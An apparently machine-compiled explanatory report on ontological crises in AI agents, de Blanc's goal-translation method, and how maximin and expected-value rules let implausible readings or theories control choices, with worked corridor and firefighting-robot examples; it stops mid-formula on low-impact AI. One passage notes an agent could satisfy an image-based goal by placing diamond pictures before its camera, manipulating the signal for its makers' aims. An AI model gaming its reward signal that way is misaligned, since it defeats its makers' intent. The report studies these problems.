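# When one implausible reading of a goal controls a cautious agent's choice

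## How a goal comes to have several readings, and what maximin does with them

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions by predicting their results and scoring them. It predicts results using a world-model, or ontology, which describes the states the world can be in and how actions change them. It scores them using a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in the model, with higher numbers for better states. A utility function that counts atoms therefore needs a model that includes atoms.

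When an agent replaces its model with a better one, its old utility function may be undefined on the new model's states. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent then has to carry its goal over to the new model (goal translation), and more than one way may look possible. Each way yields a reading of the goal, which is a candidate utility function over the new states.

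A cautious designer may not want the agent to rely on a single reading. The agent could instead consider a set of readings, the candidate set, and take the action whose lowest score across that set is highest, a rule called maximin. This guards against picking the wrong reading, but because only the lowest score counts, one bizarre reading with almost no support can determine the agent's action. Removing bizarre readings first would help, but it may force the designer to choose between readings, which maximin was adopted to avoid. Whether it does depends on the grounds for removing a reading, and so on where the readings come from.

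### Diamonds before and after nuclear physics

*Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the standard example, an agent built to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define precisely as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the makers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. In the agent's model, an atom is a basic object with a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the atoms numbered 6 whose list contains exactly four other atoms numbered 6.

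Then the agent discovers that atoms have parts. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and nothing in it is labeled 6. By common sense, a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, so the utility function should count such nuclei. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that no known formula would produce the common-sense result.

Common sense also leaves gaps. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same chemical bonds. The makers had never heard of neutrons, so their definition doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 is a diamond. One reading counts carbon-14 and another excludes it. A third, much stranger reading counts only carbon atoms that have no parts, so under that reading every diamond in the real universe is worth nothing.

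That third reading can arise by accident. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, has unlimited computing power and weighs all computable hypotheses about its surroundings. Arbital describes a variant that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Evidence of quantum physics cannot make it consider any others, so it settles on the simplest classical hypothesis that fits, which is that an enormous computer built of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe where the computer stands.

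Arbital adds that an agent that did believe in quantum physics, but whose utility function was constant over all quantum universes, would behave the same way. It would assign nearly all of its probability to worlds that no action could improve, so the unlikely remaining worlds would determine its choices, even if they offered no huge gain in utility.

A second source of readings is that the makers may know exactly what diamond is but not how to find it inside the agent's model. A program that predicts the webcam's images well presumably contains some description of the surroundings, but no general rule turns an arbitrary program into a count of diamonds. If the makers avoided this problem by defining the goal in terms of the images, the agent could satisfy it by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera. De Blanc rejects goals about percepts for the same reason, since an agent may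 learn to manipulate the signal that stands in for the changes its makers want.

A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that the diamond-maker shows a real difficulty. The commenter calls the problem an artefact of the toy example, which tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and point at the diamond in it, and argues that an agent that had learned the word "programmer" from experience could use the same learning to work out what a programmer is under new physics. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a related reason to worry less in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what makes agents inside their own environment hard to formalise. Everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those with tables and chairs in them, so people keep their values when the physics underneath changes. They add in a footnote that they would also like to know what happens when the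 high-level models change.

Both points count against the extreme case, since an agent that learned "diamond" by looking at diamonds would be unlikely to conclude that there are none. But neither point settles the carbon-14 case. The two readings agree on every ordinary diamond, so learning from ordinary diamonds doesn't rule out either one.

### De Blanc's way of translating a goal

De Blanc tried to translate goals mechanically, in models small enough to write down in full. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the state. The model is completely described by one table of transition probabilities for each action and one table of sensor probabilities. The available actions and sensor readings stay the same when the model changes,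 because they depend on the agent's body rather than its beliefs.

The translation runs backwards. De Blanc does not look for the new counterpart of each old state; he builds a map φ from the new states to the old ones and lets the old utility function U do the scoring. The map is stochastic, so that a new state may correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. If φ(r | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state r, the translated utility of s is

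U′(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U(r), summed over all old states r.

In the paper's notation this is U∘φ, the composition of U with φ. A new state that corresponds half to an old state worth 1 and half to an old state worth 0 gets 0.5.

Everything then hangs on the choice of φ. De Blanc asks that it depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled the states, and that it come out as nearly one-to-one as the models allow. To get there he introduces a second map in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and requires that each model be able to stand in for the other. Start from a new state, translate it into the old model, take an action there, and translate the result back: the outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. Sensor readings should match too, so that the old model's sensor predictions, reached through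 φ, come close to those of the new model. (The displayed formula in the paper has extra factors in the sensor terms that do not fit the sizes of the matrices. The prose states the condition correctly.)

De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q, it is the sum of P·log(P/Q) over all outcomes, which is zero when the two agree and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. He treats the models' own tables as the true distributions and the translated ones as the approximations. A reader in the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* objected that the paper never explains why it uses this measure, which is not symmetric. One effect of the asymmetry is that a map gets an infinite penalty if it makes the old model rule out what the agent's sensors show.

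In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small steps, a method known as hill-climbing. It found several local optima, that is, maps which no small change improves although a quite different map might be better. He ran it ten times and kept the best result. Leaving aside rounding, that map looks like this:

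| New square | Corresponds to old square |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

Only the new right end corresponds to the old right end, so the translated goal gives 1 there and 0 everywhere else, which is the answer most people would have given. De Blanc also observes that mapping to the other model and back nearly recovers the starting point, which is true for the ends. The middle square, however, returns to itself with probability only 0.276 and more often lands on one of its neighbours.

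De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models, and too computationally demanding for large ones. Another reader in the forum thread thought it was too early to look for an algorithm, because choosing an ontology involves so many philosophical problems. De Blanc keeps only the best-scoring map among the several local optima. An agent less sure that the best score marks the right translation might keep all the maps, and would then need a rule for acting on several readings at once.

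### Two rules for acting on several readings

Under the familiar expected-value rule, the agent gives each reading a weight for how likely it is to be the right one, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies each reading's score for an action by the reading's weight, adds the products, and picks the action with the highest total. Maximin uses no weights. If V_R(a) is the value of action a under reading R, maximin finds the smallest V_R(a) for each action across every R in the candidate set, then picks the action for which that smallest value is largest.

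Maximin is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to say how likely each reading is. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who discussed the rule in 2023, calls every rule for deciding without probabilities terrible, including maximin, and doubts that a decision-maker is ever really unable to assign them. That doubt is harder to sustain for readings of a goal than for ordinary events, because it is unclear what observation would show that carbon-14 "really" counts.

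De Blanc's paper doesn't compare decision rules, so the following example is this report's own extension of his corridor. Reading A is the translation he found, which gives 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. He also mentions an alternative that stretches plausibility slightly, in which the agent should stand one step short of the right end because the corridor turned out longer than expected. Reading B represents this alternative by giving 1 on the fourth square and 0 elsewhere. Suppose each reading scores a plan by its average value over time, and the agent stays in the corridor so long that moving between squares takes up almost none of its time. With A and B as the candidates, maximin has the agent spend half its time on each square, which scores 0.5 under both readings. This is a fair compromise between two views that a sensible person might hold, and it shows why someone would want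 the rule.

Now replace B with a bizarre reading C, which gives 1 at the left end and 0 elsewhere. Nobody who told an agent to stand at the right end meant this. Time in the middle squares is worth nothing under either reading, so the agent spends all its time at the two ends. Let q be the share it spends at the right end and 1 − q the share at the left. The plan scores q under reading A and 1 − q under reading C. The lower score is highest when the two are equal, at q = 1/2. The agent therefore divides its time equally between the two ends, as it did with the reasonable reading B.

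It gets worse when C has less to offer. Let C give only 0.1 at the left end. The plan's score under C is now 0.1(1 − q), and maximin again equalises the two:

q = 0.1(1 − q), so 1.1q = 0.1, and q = 1/11.

The agent spends 1/11 of its time at the right end and 10/11 at the left. This lowers its score under reading A from a possible 1 to about 0.09, and achieves a score of only about 0.09 under C. If C gives a score of c at the left end, the agent spends a fraction q = c/(1 + c) of its time at the right end, so the harder a reading is to satisfy, the more time the agent spends satisfying it. At c = 0.01, the agent is at the right end for one step in 101.

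The pattern fails only when c = 0. Reading C then scores every plan zero, so all plans have the same worst score and maximin ranks them equally. These figures also depend on the baseline, which is the outcome that every reading scores as zero. Here, the baseline is standing on one of the middle squares.

Expected value gives a different answer. Suppose the agent gives A a weight of 0.999 and C a weight of 0.001. The table sets the two rules side by side for the version of C that offers 0.1:

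| Share of time at right end | Value under A | Value under C | Lower of the two | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 0.5 |
| 1/11 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0001 |

An agent that maximises expected value stays at the right end. Maximin ignores weights, so cutting C's weight to one in a billion would not change its choice. But the expected-value agent would also move to the left end for good if C gave more than 999 there, because that value multiplied by C's weight of 0.001 would exceed 0.999. Both rules can therefore be controlled by a possibility of very low weight, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Such a reading controls expected value only if its stake is large enough to make up for its small weight, whereas it controls maximin whenever it is in the candidate set and scores lowest.

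The same arithmetic could apply to the diamond-maker. The reading on which only carbon without parts counts resembles C with a very small c, because almost nothing the agent can do in a quantum universe scores on it. If the candidate set includes that reading, all readings are measured on one scale, and effort divides between them as time does in the corridor, then an agent using maximin would spend nearly all its effort pursuing classical atoms that almost certainly do not exist.

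### What matching predictions can exclude

De Blanc's method would never have produced the bizarre reading C, for a principled reason. For U∘φ to equal C, the map must send the new left end to the old right end with certainty. But an agent at the right end in the old model sees the "right end" signal, while an agent at the left end in the new model sees the "left end" signal. The translated prediction gives zero probability to the signal the agent sees, so the penalty is infinite. The weaker version of C also fails. It requires that the new right end never correspond to the old right end, so the old model would never predict the "right end" signal that the agent always receives there.

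Movement also counts against C if the map behind it is a full mirror image of the corridor, because that map would turn a step left in the old model into a step right in the new one.

The test used the two models, the sensors and the actions, but not the agent's goal, so a designer with no view about which end is better could have carried it out. The exclusion does depend on what the agent can sense and do. If the agent sensed only "end" or "not end", and its two actions were a step towards the nearer end and a step away from it, the mirrored map would fit exactly as well as the straight one. A and C would then differ only in the labels "left" and "right", which the method must ignore under de Blanc's first requirement.

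The same test removes reading B. B requires the fourth square to correspond to the old right end, but the sensors there show "neither end". A thoughtful person might defend B, yet it receives the same infinite penalty as C, so the test does not measure how reasonable a reading is.

The test does little to separate readings when the sensors show no difference between them. Suppose the original goal had been to stand on the second of the four squares. One map treats the middle square of the new corridor as that square, and another treats it as the old third square. Both correctly predict "neither end", so their sensor scores are identical. Movement cannot separate them either. Reflecting both corridors and swapping left with right turns each map into the other, so their total scores must be equal. De Blanc's best map splits the middle square 0.503 to 0.496 between the two old squares, and the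 small difference probably reflects where the search happened to stop.

The translated goal therefore gives the middle square a value of 0.503. This is an expected value that averages a yes and a no with nearly equal weights, so it does not settle whether the square counts. Often the agent can avoid the issue by standing on the new second square, which both maps accept. If something blocks that square, the agent has to act on an answer that the two models do not contain. A person might settle the matter by asking why anyone wanted the second square. The middle square is a poor substitute if they wanted the square next to the left end, but exactly right if they wanted the one two steps from the right end. Both descriptions fitted the old square, so choosing between them requires knowing the purpose behind the goal.

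### Translation without knowing the purpose

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows exactly when the models alone are enough in one class of cases. Two agents make identical predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must make two parts of the observations independent once its value is known. The first agent can then be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's, whichever such variable the second agent uses, if and only if the first agent's variable can also be worked out from either part alone. A variable with both properties is called a natural latent.

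In one direction of their proof, anything that can be recovered from either part alone is information the two parts share. All shared information must pass through the second agent's variable, so that variable determines the first agent's. In the other direction, the second agent could use either part of the observations as its hidden variable. The guarantee covers both choices, so the first agent's variable must be recoverable from each part.

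Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. It can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and it accounts for everything that distant chunks have in common. De Blanc's opening example also uses temperature. An agent taught classical physics has to keep a region at a given temperature, and then it learns quantum mechanics. Goals like this should survive a change of model. But Wentworth and Lorell also show that a natural latent need not exist for a given set of observations. Where one does exist, their theorem guarantees that a concept can be translated, but not that it is the concept the makers cared about.

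*Implications of automated ontology identification* addresses that last gap. It describes a hypothetical program that learns to answer a question from cases people can judge, never answers yes when the truth is no, and always gives at least one correct yes outside the cases it learned from. One could add the new answers to the training examples and run the program again, repeatedly. If this process never gets stuck early, it ends with correct answers to every case, including cases so unfamiliar that people would have to revise the concept before they could judge them.

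How people revise a concept depends on what they want it for. In the write-up's example, a paragliding event sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed, until a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have adjusted the categories in several ways, and they chose according to their purposes. A program that extended concepts correctly in all such cases would have to reflect those purposes, although its training examples contained only plain factual answers. According to the write-up, building the program to stop before it reaches unfamiliar cases does not help, because knowing where to stop takes the same knowledge.

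In the discussion beneath it, a defender of the argument offers a sharper example, a surgical plan that would turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all be in order, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A diamond turned into its mirror image would still be a good diamond. The same geometric change defeats one goal but not the other, and we can't tell which from the geometry alone.

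The write-up gives no formal proof of impossibility, and some readers disagreed with its argument. One replied that the question was supposed to exclude ambiguous cases, and that the argument brings them back in by widening the set of cases halfway through. Another expected that around any set of examples there is a zone where extending the concept is definitely safe, if only because it includes whatever follows logically from the examples. The corridor example supports the second reader up to a point, since the sensors rule out reading C without reference to the agent's purposes. The mirrored dog example suggests that someone who does not already know what the goal is for cannot tell where the safe zone ends. A designer who wants to remove readings from the candidate set before applying maximin therefore needs grounds for exclusion that also work in harder cases than the corridor. It is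 unclear whether anyone can state such grounds in general without first having chosen the right reading.

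## A firefighting robot and the proof that maximin is fanatical

Philosophers first discussed fanaticism as a problem for expected value, and the oldest example is Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that a person who is unsure whether God exists should live as a believer, because the reward is infinite if God exists and the believer gives up only some worldly pleasures if not. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero, however small, is still infinite, so the expected-value rule favors living as a believer over any option with a finite expected value.

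Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's reply to Pascal that every option carries some small chance of ending in belief in God. If belief earns an infinite reward, every option has infinite expected value, so comparing expected values can no longer rank them.

But a very large finite reward is enough to raise the problem. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines Fanaticism as the claim that for every probability ε above zero and every finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise 0, is better than getting v for certain. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives a numerical example. A donor can either save a thousand lives for certain or fund research with a one in 10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, so the expected-value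 rule favours it, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

Wilkinson accepts this kind of result. One of his arguments, taken from Nicholas Beckstead, does not assume the expected-value rule. A 0.999999 chance of saving ten billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Reducing the chance again by the same tiny proportion, while enormously increasing the number of lives, seems to make the gamble better still. If every such step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, then after about 21 million steps, a gamble with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of saving anyone is better than saving one life for certain.

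Anyone who rejects the conclusion but accepts that "better than" is transitive has to hold that the chain breaks somewhere, at a point where no increase in lives makes up for a minute drop in probability. Wilkinson grants that some people will find this easy to accept, but argues that the consequences are much harder to accept if multiplying all the values by the same number should never change a ranking. An astronomical reward at a probability just below the break would then be no better than a trivial reward at a probability just above it.

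Barrett's case against Fanaticism is partly practical. Nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is impossible, so a fanatical agent would spend all its effort on tiny increases in the probability of achieving it. He answers the chain argument by treating some probabilities as negligible, with a vague boundary between those and the rest. Similarly, a heap of sand differs from a few grains, even though removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. This is a fair answer to the argument, but anyone who programs an agent still has to choose an exact cutoff for negligible probabilities.

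Maximin is not fanatical by Wilkinson's definition. The worst result of the gamble is 0 and the worst result of the safe option is v, so maximin picks the safe option whenever v is above 0. A broader definition that doesn't mention large rewards is needed to show that maximin also lets very unlikely possibilities control the choice.

### The robot in the hallway

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) provides such a definition. The paper is about how an agent should act when unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gives every action a number, called its choiceworthiness, which is negative if the action is bad. The agent has a credence in each theory, a weight between 0 and 1. The leading proposal, maximising expected choiceworthiness, is the expected-value rule with ethical theories in place of possible outcomes.

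In the example, a small firefighting robot is in a smoke-filled hallway, and the human firefighters will need about five minutes to reach it. The door on the right is open, and a person has collapsed in the burning room behind it. The fire will consume that room before the firefighters arrive unless the robot holds back the flames. The door on the left is closed. Four people live behind it, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are still inside. It could break down the door just in time for the firefighters to get them out, but it can't attend to both rooms.

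The robot's version of utilitarianism counts the expected number of lives saved, which is two in the room on the left and one in the room on the right. Its version of deontology, or duty-based ethics, includes an absolute obligation to save a person who is visibly about to die. Deontology therefore favors the room on the right, and failing to save the person there is a very serious wrong. Most of the people the robot serves are utilitarians, so it gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.99 and deontology 0.01.

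| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Expected value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 | −10,000 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 | −1,000 |

The robot enters the right room under both expected value and maximin, even though it has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which favors the left room. The left room is better by 1 under utilitarianism and worse by 9,000 under deontology, so under expected value the robot would switch to the left room if its credence in deontology fell below 1 in 9,001. Under maximin it would enter the right room at any credence in deontology above zero.

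Szabo and colleagues assume that all the theories share one numerical scale with the same zero. Without an assumption like this, the robot could not add the numbers or find the lowest. The large deontological values represent the strength of an obligation. They defend the size of these values by citing real prohibitions, such as the ban on torture in international law, which applies even when torture is the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

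### When a few theories settle the ranking

The formal definition starts from an ethical framework F = (T, c), where T is a set of theories and c gives their credences, which add up to 1. A decision rule f takes the framework and a set of actions A and produces a ranking of the actions, f(F, A). Now divide T into two groups, T_d and T_y. Let F_d be the framework that contains only the theories in T_d, with their credences scaled up to total 1, and let F_y be the same for T_y. The group T_d is a dominant subset if

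f(F, A) = f(F_d, A) and f(F_d, A) ≠ f(F_y, A).

The full ranking is the same one that T_d would produce alone, even though the remaining theories would produce a different one. In the hallway example, deontology by itself is a dominant subset under both rules.

A dominant subset does not always mean that the rule is bad. Suppose two theories have equal credence and exactly opposite values, so that the two rooms tie. A third theory with a credence of 0.01 could then break the tie, and few people would object. Szabo and colleagues therefore use the word fanaticism only for a systematic weakness. A rule is k-fanatical, for some k between 0 and 0.5, if for every framework F_y and every set of two or more actions, we can add theories with a total credence of at most k that form a dominant subset. A rule that is k-fanatical for every such k, no matter how small, is Pascalian.

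On this measure, a rule is better if a theory needs a credence of at least 0.3 to control the agent's choice than if a credence of 0.01 is enough. The paper doesn't set a threshold for low credence.

### How the two proofs differ

Theorem 12 in the paper states that the expected-value rule is Pascalian. To prove it, Szabo and colleagues construct a theory that determines the ranking of actions when added to any given framework. They number the actions from 1 to n in any order that does not put the current favourite last. The new theory has credence c and gives action i the value i·m/c, where m is a fixed positive number. The rule multiplies this value by c, leaving i·m. The new theory thus adds m to the first action's total, 2m to the second's, and so on. If m is larger than any difference between the existing totals, the new totals rank the actions in numerical order, with action n highest.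 They set m = 2s + 1, where s is the largest existing total, ignoring minus signs.

In the hallway with only utilitarianism, s is 2 and m is 5. A new theory with a credence of 0.01 can reverse the choice by giving the left room 500 and the right room 1,000, which makes the totals 4.01 and 8.02. The values in this construction must grow as the credence shrinks, so at a credence of one in a million they are 5 million and 10 million.

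Theorem 13 states that maximin is Pascalian too, and its proof is shorter. Let b be the lowest value that any existing theory gives to any action. Suppose we add a theory that gives the current top-ranked action b − 2 and every other action b − 1. The new theory then gives every action its lowest value, so maximin ranks the actions as that theory does, with the formerly top-ranked action last. The argument does not depend on the new theory's credence.

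The published proof contains a slip here. It starts from the action whose lowest value is smallest, which maximin ranks last, but treats it as the one maximin prefers. The proof should start from the action whose lowest value is largest, and the new values must lie below every existing value, as in the version above. The theorem holds with these corrections. The same idea also proves a stronger result, that a theory whose values all lie below the existing ones can impose its full ranking, whatever that ranking is.

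In the hallway, b is −2, so the new theory gives −4 to the left room and −3 to the right. These values are small, and the stakes are no higher under the new theory than under utilitarianism, but maximin still sends the robot to the right. Maximizing expected value would send it there only if the credence in the new theory were at least one half.

A theory that never gives an option its lowest value has no effect on maximin's choice, but it still affects the expected value. Szabo and colleagues replace the original deontology with an optimistic version that gives the left room 1,000 and the right room 2,000. The lowest values are now the utilitarian ones, −1 and −2, so maximin picks the left room. The expected values are 9.01 and 18.02, so expected value picks the right room. The next table compares the three theories, each added to utilitarianism with a credence of 0.01. The right room is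 better under all three.

| Added theory | Left | Right | Expected value picks | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original deontology | −10,000 | −1,000 | right | right |
| Mildly pessimistic | −4 | −3 | left | right |
| Optimistic | 1,000 | 2,000 | right | left |

Expected value depends on the difference between two actions' values under each theory, multiplied by that theory's weight, while maximin depends on how low the values are. Subtracting 3,000 from both of the optimistic theory's values leaves the difference between the rooms at 1,000. Both expected values drop by 30, to −20.99 for the room on the left and −11.98 for the room on the right, so expected value still favors the room on the right. Maximin switches from left to right. Shifting a theory's baseline can therefore give it control over maximin's choice, or take that control away, without changing how the theory ranks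 the actions or the difference between their values.

A theory can distort a cautious agent's choice even if it doesn't assign lower values than the other theories everywhere. In the corridor example, the bizarre reading gave the lowest value at only one end, yet the agent still spent ten elevenths of its time on that reading.

### Trimming and the median

Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements for expected value, both borrowed from statistics, where a few extreme figures can distort an average. The first is the trimmed mean. For each action, the agent ranks the theories by the value they assign to it, then removes theories from the bottom until removing another would take their combined credence above k. It does the same from the top and averages the rest. With k = 0.1, the robot removes deontology for both rooms. The left room then scores −1 and the right room −2, so the robot goes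 left.

(The paper's formula does not scale the remaining weights back up to 1, so strictly it gives −0.99 and −1.98. This makes no difference here, but it could distort a comparison in which one action loses more weight than another.)

By Theorem 14, the trimmed mean is not fanatical for any credence up to k, but it is fanatical for every credence above k. A theory with more weight than k is never trimmed away completely, so with large enough stakes it can dominate just as it would under expected value. Trimming can also make the agent ignore serious risks. If k is 0.1, and a theory with a credence of one in ten gives some action a disastrously low value, the agent ignores that value, even though it is not fanatical to worry about a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

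The second replacement is the weighted median, which takes trimming as far as it can go. An action's score is the middle value in its list, with at most half of the credence on theories that value the action lower and at most half on theories that value it higher. In the hallway this again gives −1 for the left room and −2 for the right. By Theorem 15, the median is not k-fanatical for any k below 0.5. The proof starts with a framework containing a single theory. If the theories added to it have a total credence below one half, the original theory keeps more than half, so its value is always the median.

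This guarantee is limited because a rule counts as k-fanatical only if every framework is open to a takeover. If even one framework is not, the rule is not k-fanatical, but other frameworks may still be open to a takeover, as this example shows.

| | Theory 1 (0.49) | Theory 2 (0.49) | Theory 3 (0.02) | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | −90 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 80 | −100 | 1 | 1 |

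Theories with 98% of the credence rank left above right, and so does the median if the third theory is excluded. Including it makes the median rank right above left, because that theory's values are always in the middle. Expected value would rank left higher. The median protects an agent's choice from extreme theories, but a moderate theory with very little credence can still determine that choice.

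Szabo and colleagues acknowledge a different drawback. If one theory has more than half the credence, the other theories don't affect the median, however high their stakes. Baker gives an example, although he uses it against another proposal. One theory, with a credence of 0.49, assigns 100,000 to the first of two actions and 0 to the second. The other, with a credence of 0.51, assigns them 0 and 10,000. Most people would take the first action, but the second has the higher median. Trimming with k = 0.1 would keep both theories and favor the first action. Szabo and colleagues think the best compromise is probably a moderate amount of trimming, but they leave the right amount to future work.

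### Capping and rescaling the values

Instead of removing theories, an agent could limit how large their values can get. Baker considers a function that leaves small values nearly unchanged but keeps every value between −100 and 100. He tries it on an agent with a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one. The moderate theory assigns 10 to the first action and 5 to the second, while the fanatical theory assigns them 5 and 1,000,000. Expected value favours the second action by about 15 to 10, but with the cap the first action wins by about 9.97 to 5. However, the cap gives the wrong answer in Baker's high-stakes case, where it turns both 100,000 and 10,000 into 100, so the second action there wins by 51 to 49.

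A cap of this kind does not change which action maximin selects. It shrinks the gaps between values but keeps their order, so the action with the highest minimum still has the highest minimum afterwards.

Another approach is to rescale the theories so that each has the same influence for the same credence. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord do this by stretching or compressing each theory's values, without changing their mean, until their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1. They then compare options by expected value.

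MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the method to an agent who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which one person's wellbeing can't be compared with another's. The agent can save a hundred lives or prevent someone else's headache. Because the second view doesn't compare the two, one way of filling in numbers for it assigns a trillion to preventing the headache and 1 to saving the lives, and expected value would then favour preventing the headache. After rescaling, expected value favours saving the lives however the numbers are filled in. They do not claim to have fully resolved the problem of fanaticism, but they do not think it defeats their account.

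Rescaling also works for the robot. When there are only two actions, every theory that distinguishes them gives them rescaled values 2 apart. Utilitarianism then favours the left room by 2 with a weight of 0.99, and deontology favours the right room by 2 with a weight of 0.01, so the left room wins by 1.96.

Baker objects that the method achieves this by discarding the stakes altogether. He imagines someone who has equal credence in two outlooks. One is Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give up a great deal to help the poor. The other is Dudeism, a religion modelled on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which advises its followers to take it easy. After rescaling, the two carry equal weight in determining how this person should live. Baker thinks the person should plainly put more time and money into helping others than into bowling, because so much more is at stake if Singer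 is right. He finds it hard to see how any version of expected value could reflect real differences in stakes and still avoid fanaticism.

The objection that rescaling ignores which theory has more at stake is strong when the stakes under the two theories can be compared. It is weaker when they can't be, because then there is no fact about which theory has more at stake for rescaling to ignore. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord designed the method mainly for those cases.

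Like capping, rescaling doesn't fix maximin. It leaves deontology's mean in the hallway at −5,500, with the left room at −5,501 and the right at −5,499. Utilitarianism's new values are −0.5 for the left room and −2.5 for the right. Deontology still gives the lowest value for each room, so maximin still sends the robot to the right. Moving every mean to zero as well would only produce a tie, because each room's lowest value would be −1.

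Baker also considers leaving out every theory that the agent knows to be false, even if the agent still gives it some credence. He argues that some fanatical theories would remain. If theories share a scale, any theory has amplified versions, which rank all actions the same way and for the same reasons but with values many times larger. The agent can't tell a theory from its amplified versions by ordinary moral argument, so it doesn't know that all the high-stakes theories are false.

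### From ethical theories to readings of one goal

Szabo and colleagues wrote about ethical theories, but their proofs use only a set of functions that give numbers to actions, with a weight for each function. Readings of a goal fit that description, with V_R(a) in place of choiceworthiness, so the theorems apply to them whenever the readings share a scale and a new reading may have any values.

Translating an old goal limits the values a reading can assign. In de Blanc's method, every translated value is an average of values in the original utility function, so no reading can assign a value above the original maximum or below the original minimum. This rules out amplified readings and the enormous stakes that make expected value fanatical. If the original values run from 0 to 1, a reading with a weight of 0.01 can contribute at most 0.01 to the difference in expected value between two actions.

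The limit helps maximin much less. The exact construction in Theorem 13 may fail, because there may be no room below the existing values. But suppose a sensible reading assigns two actions values of 1 and 0.5, while a bizarre reading assigns them 0.001 and 0.002. All four values are within the range, and maximin picks the second action. The agent gives up half the value it could achieve on the sensible reading to gain 0.001 on the bizarre one.

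The reason for objecting to fanaticism also changes when the rule is applied to readings of a goal. In the robot's case, a credence measures how much support a theory has in society, and Szabo and colleagues object that a fanatical rule lets the robot override nearly everyone it serves. Readings of a goal have no public support to measure, so their weights would have to express how likely it is that the makers meant each one. Maximin was appealing because nobody had to supply such numbers. The trimmed mean and the median both require them, although rough ones may be enough. To trim at k = 0.1, a designer only needs to know that the bizarre readings together weigh less than a tenth.

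How much of the original caution survives depends on the remedy. Suppose the diamond-maker gives a weight of 0.51 to the reading that counts carbon-14 and 0.49 to the reading that excludes it. Under the median, it acts on the first reading alone, which is the kind of bet a cautious designer wanted to avoid. Trimming at k = 0.1 keeps both readings, but it works less well when there are many bizarre readings, as there could well be if a program generates them. If twenty such readings each have a weight of 0.01 and all give an action very low values, their total weight is 0.2, and trimming at 0.1 removes only ten of them. The designer could raise k to 0.2, but every increase brings the cut closer to readings that a sensible person might hold.

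## Maximin over utility functions as a way to limit an AI's impact

Trimming and the median both need weights. An older proposal, from research on low-impact AI, keeps maximin, which needs none, and tries to control extreme utility functions by fixing what counts as zero. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe the aim of this research as a powerful AI that won't change the world extensively even if someone gives it a simple or dangerous goal. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review attempts to define such an agent.

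Impact is hard to define partly because the AI's world-model may change, which was also a problem for the diamond-maker. A designer could penalise an action for each thing it affects. GreaterWrong's *low impact* explains that the AI's model may be small in training, so some actions affect much less than others. Later the AI may learn physics in which every action influences every particle within its reach. All actions then get the same penalty, so the penalty no longer restrains the AI.

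*Minimax as an approach to reduced-impact AI*, a post on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, measures impact with utility functions instead. GreaterWrong lists it under the username jessicata and dates it 2 April 2015. ("Minimax" here is the rule this report calls maximin.)

### Setting zero at the status quo

The agent has a set V of utility functions, any of which might be the right one. It chooses the policy π that maximises

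min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π], where E[v(X) | O; shutdown] = 0 for every v in V.

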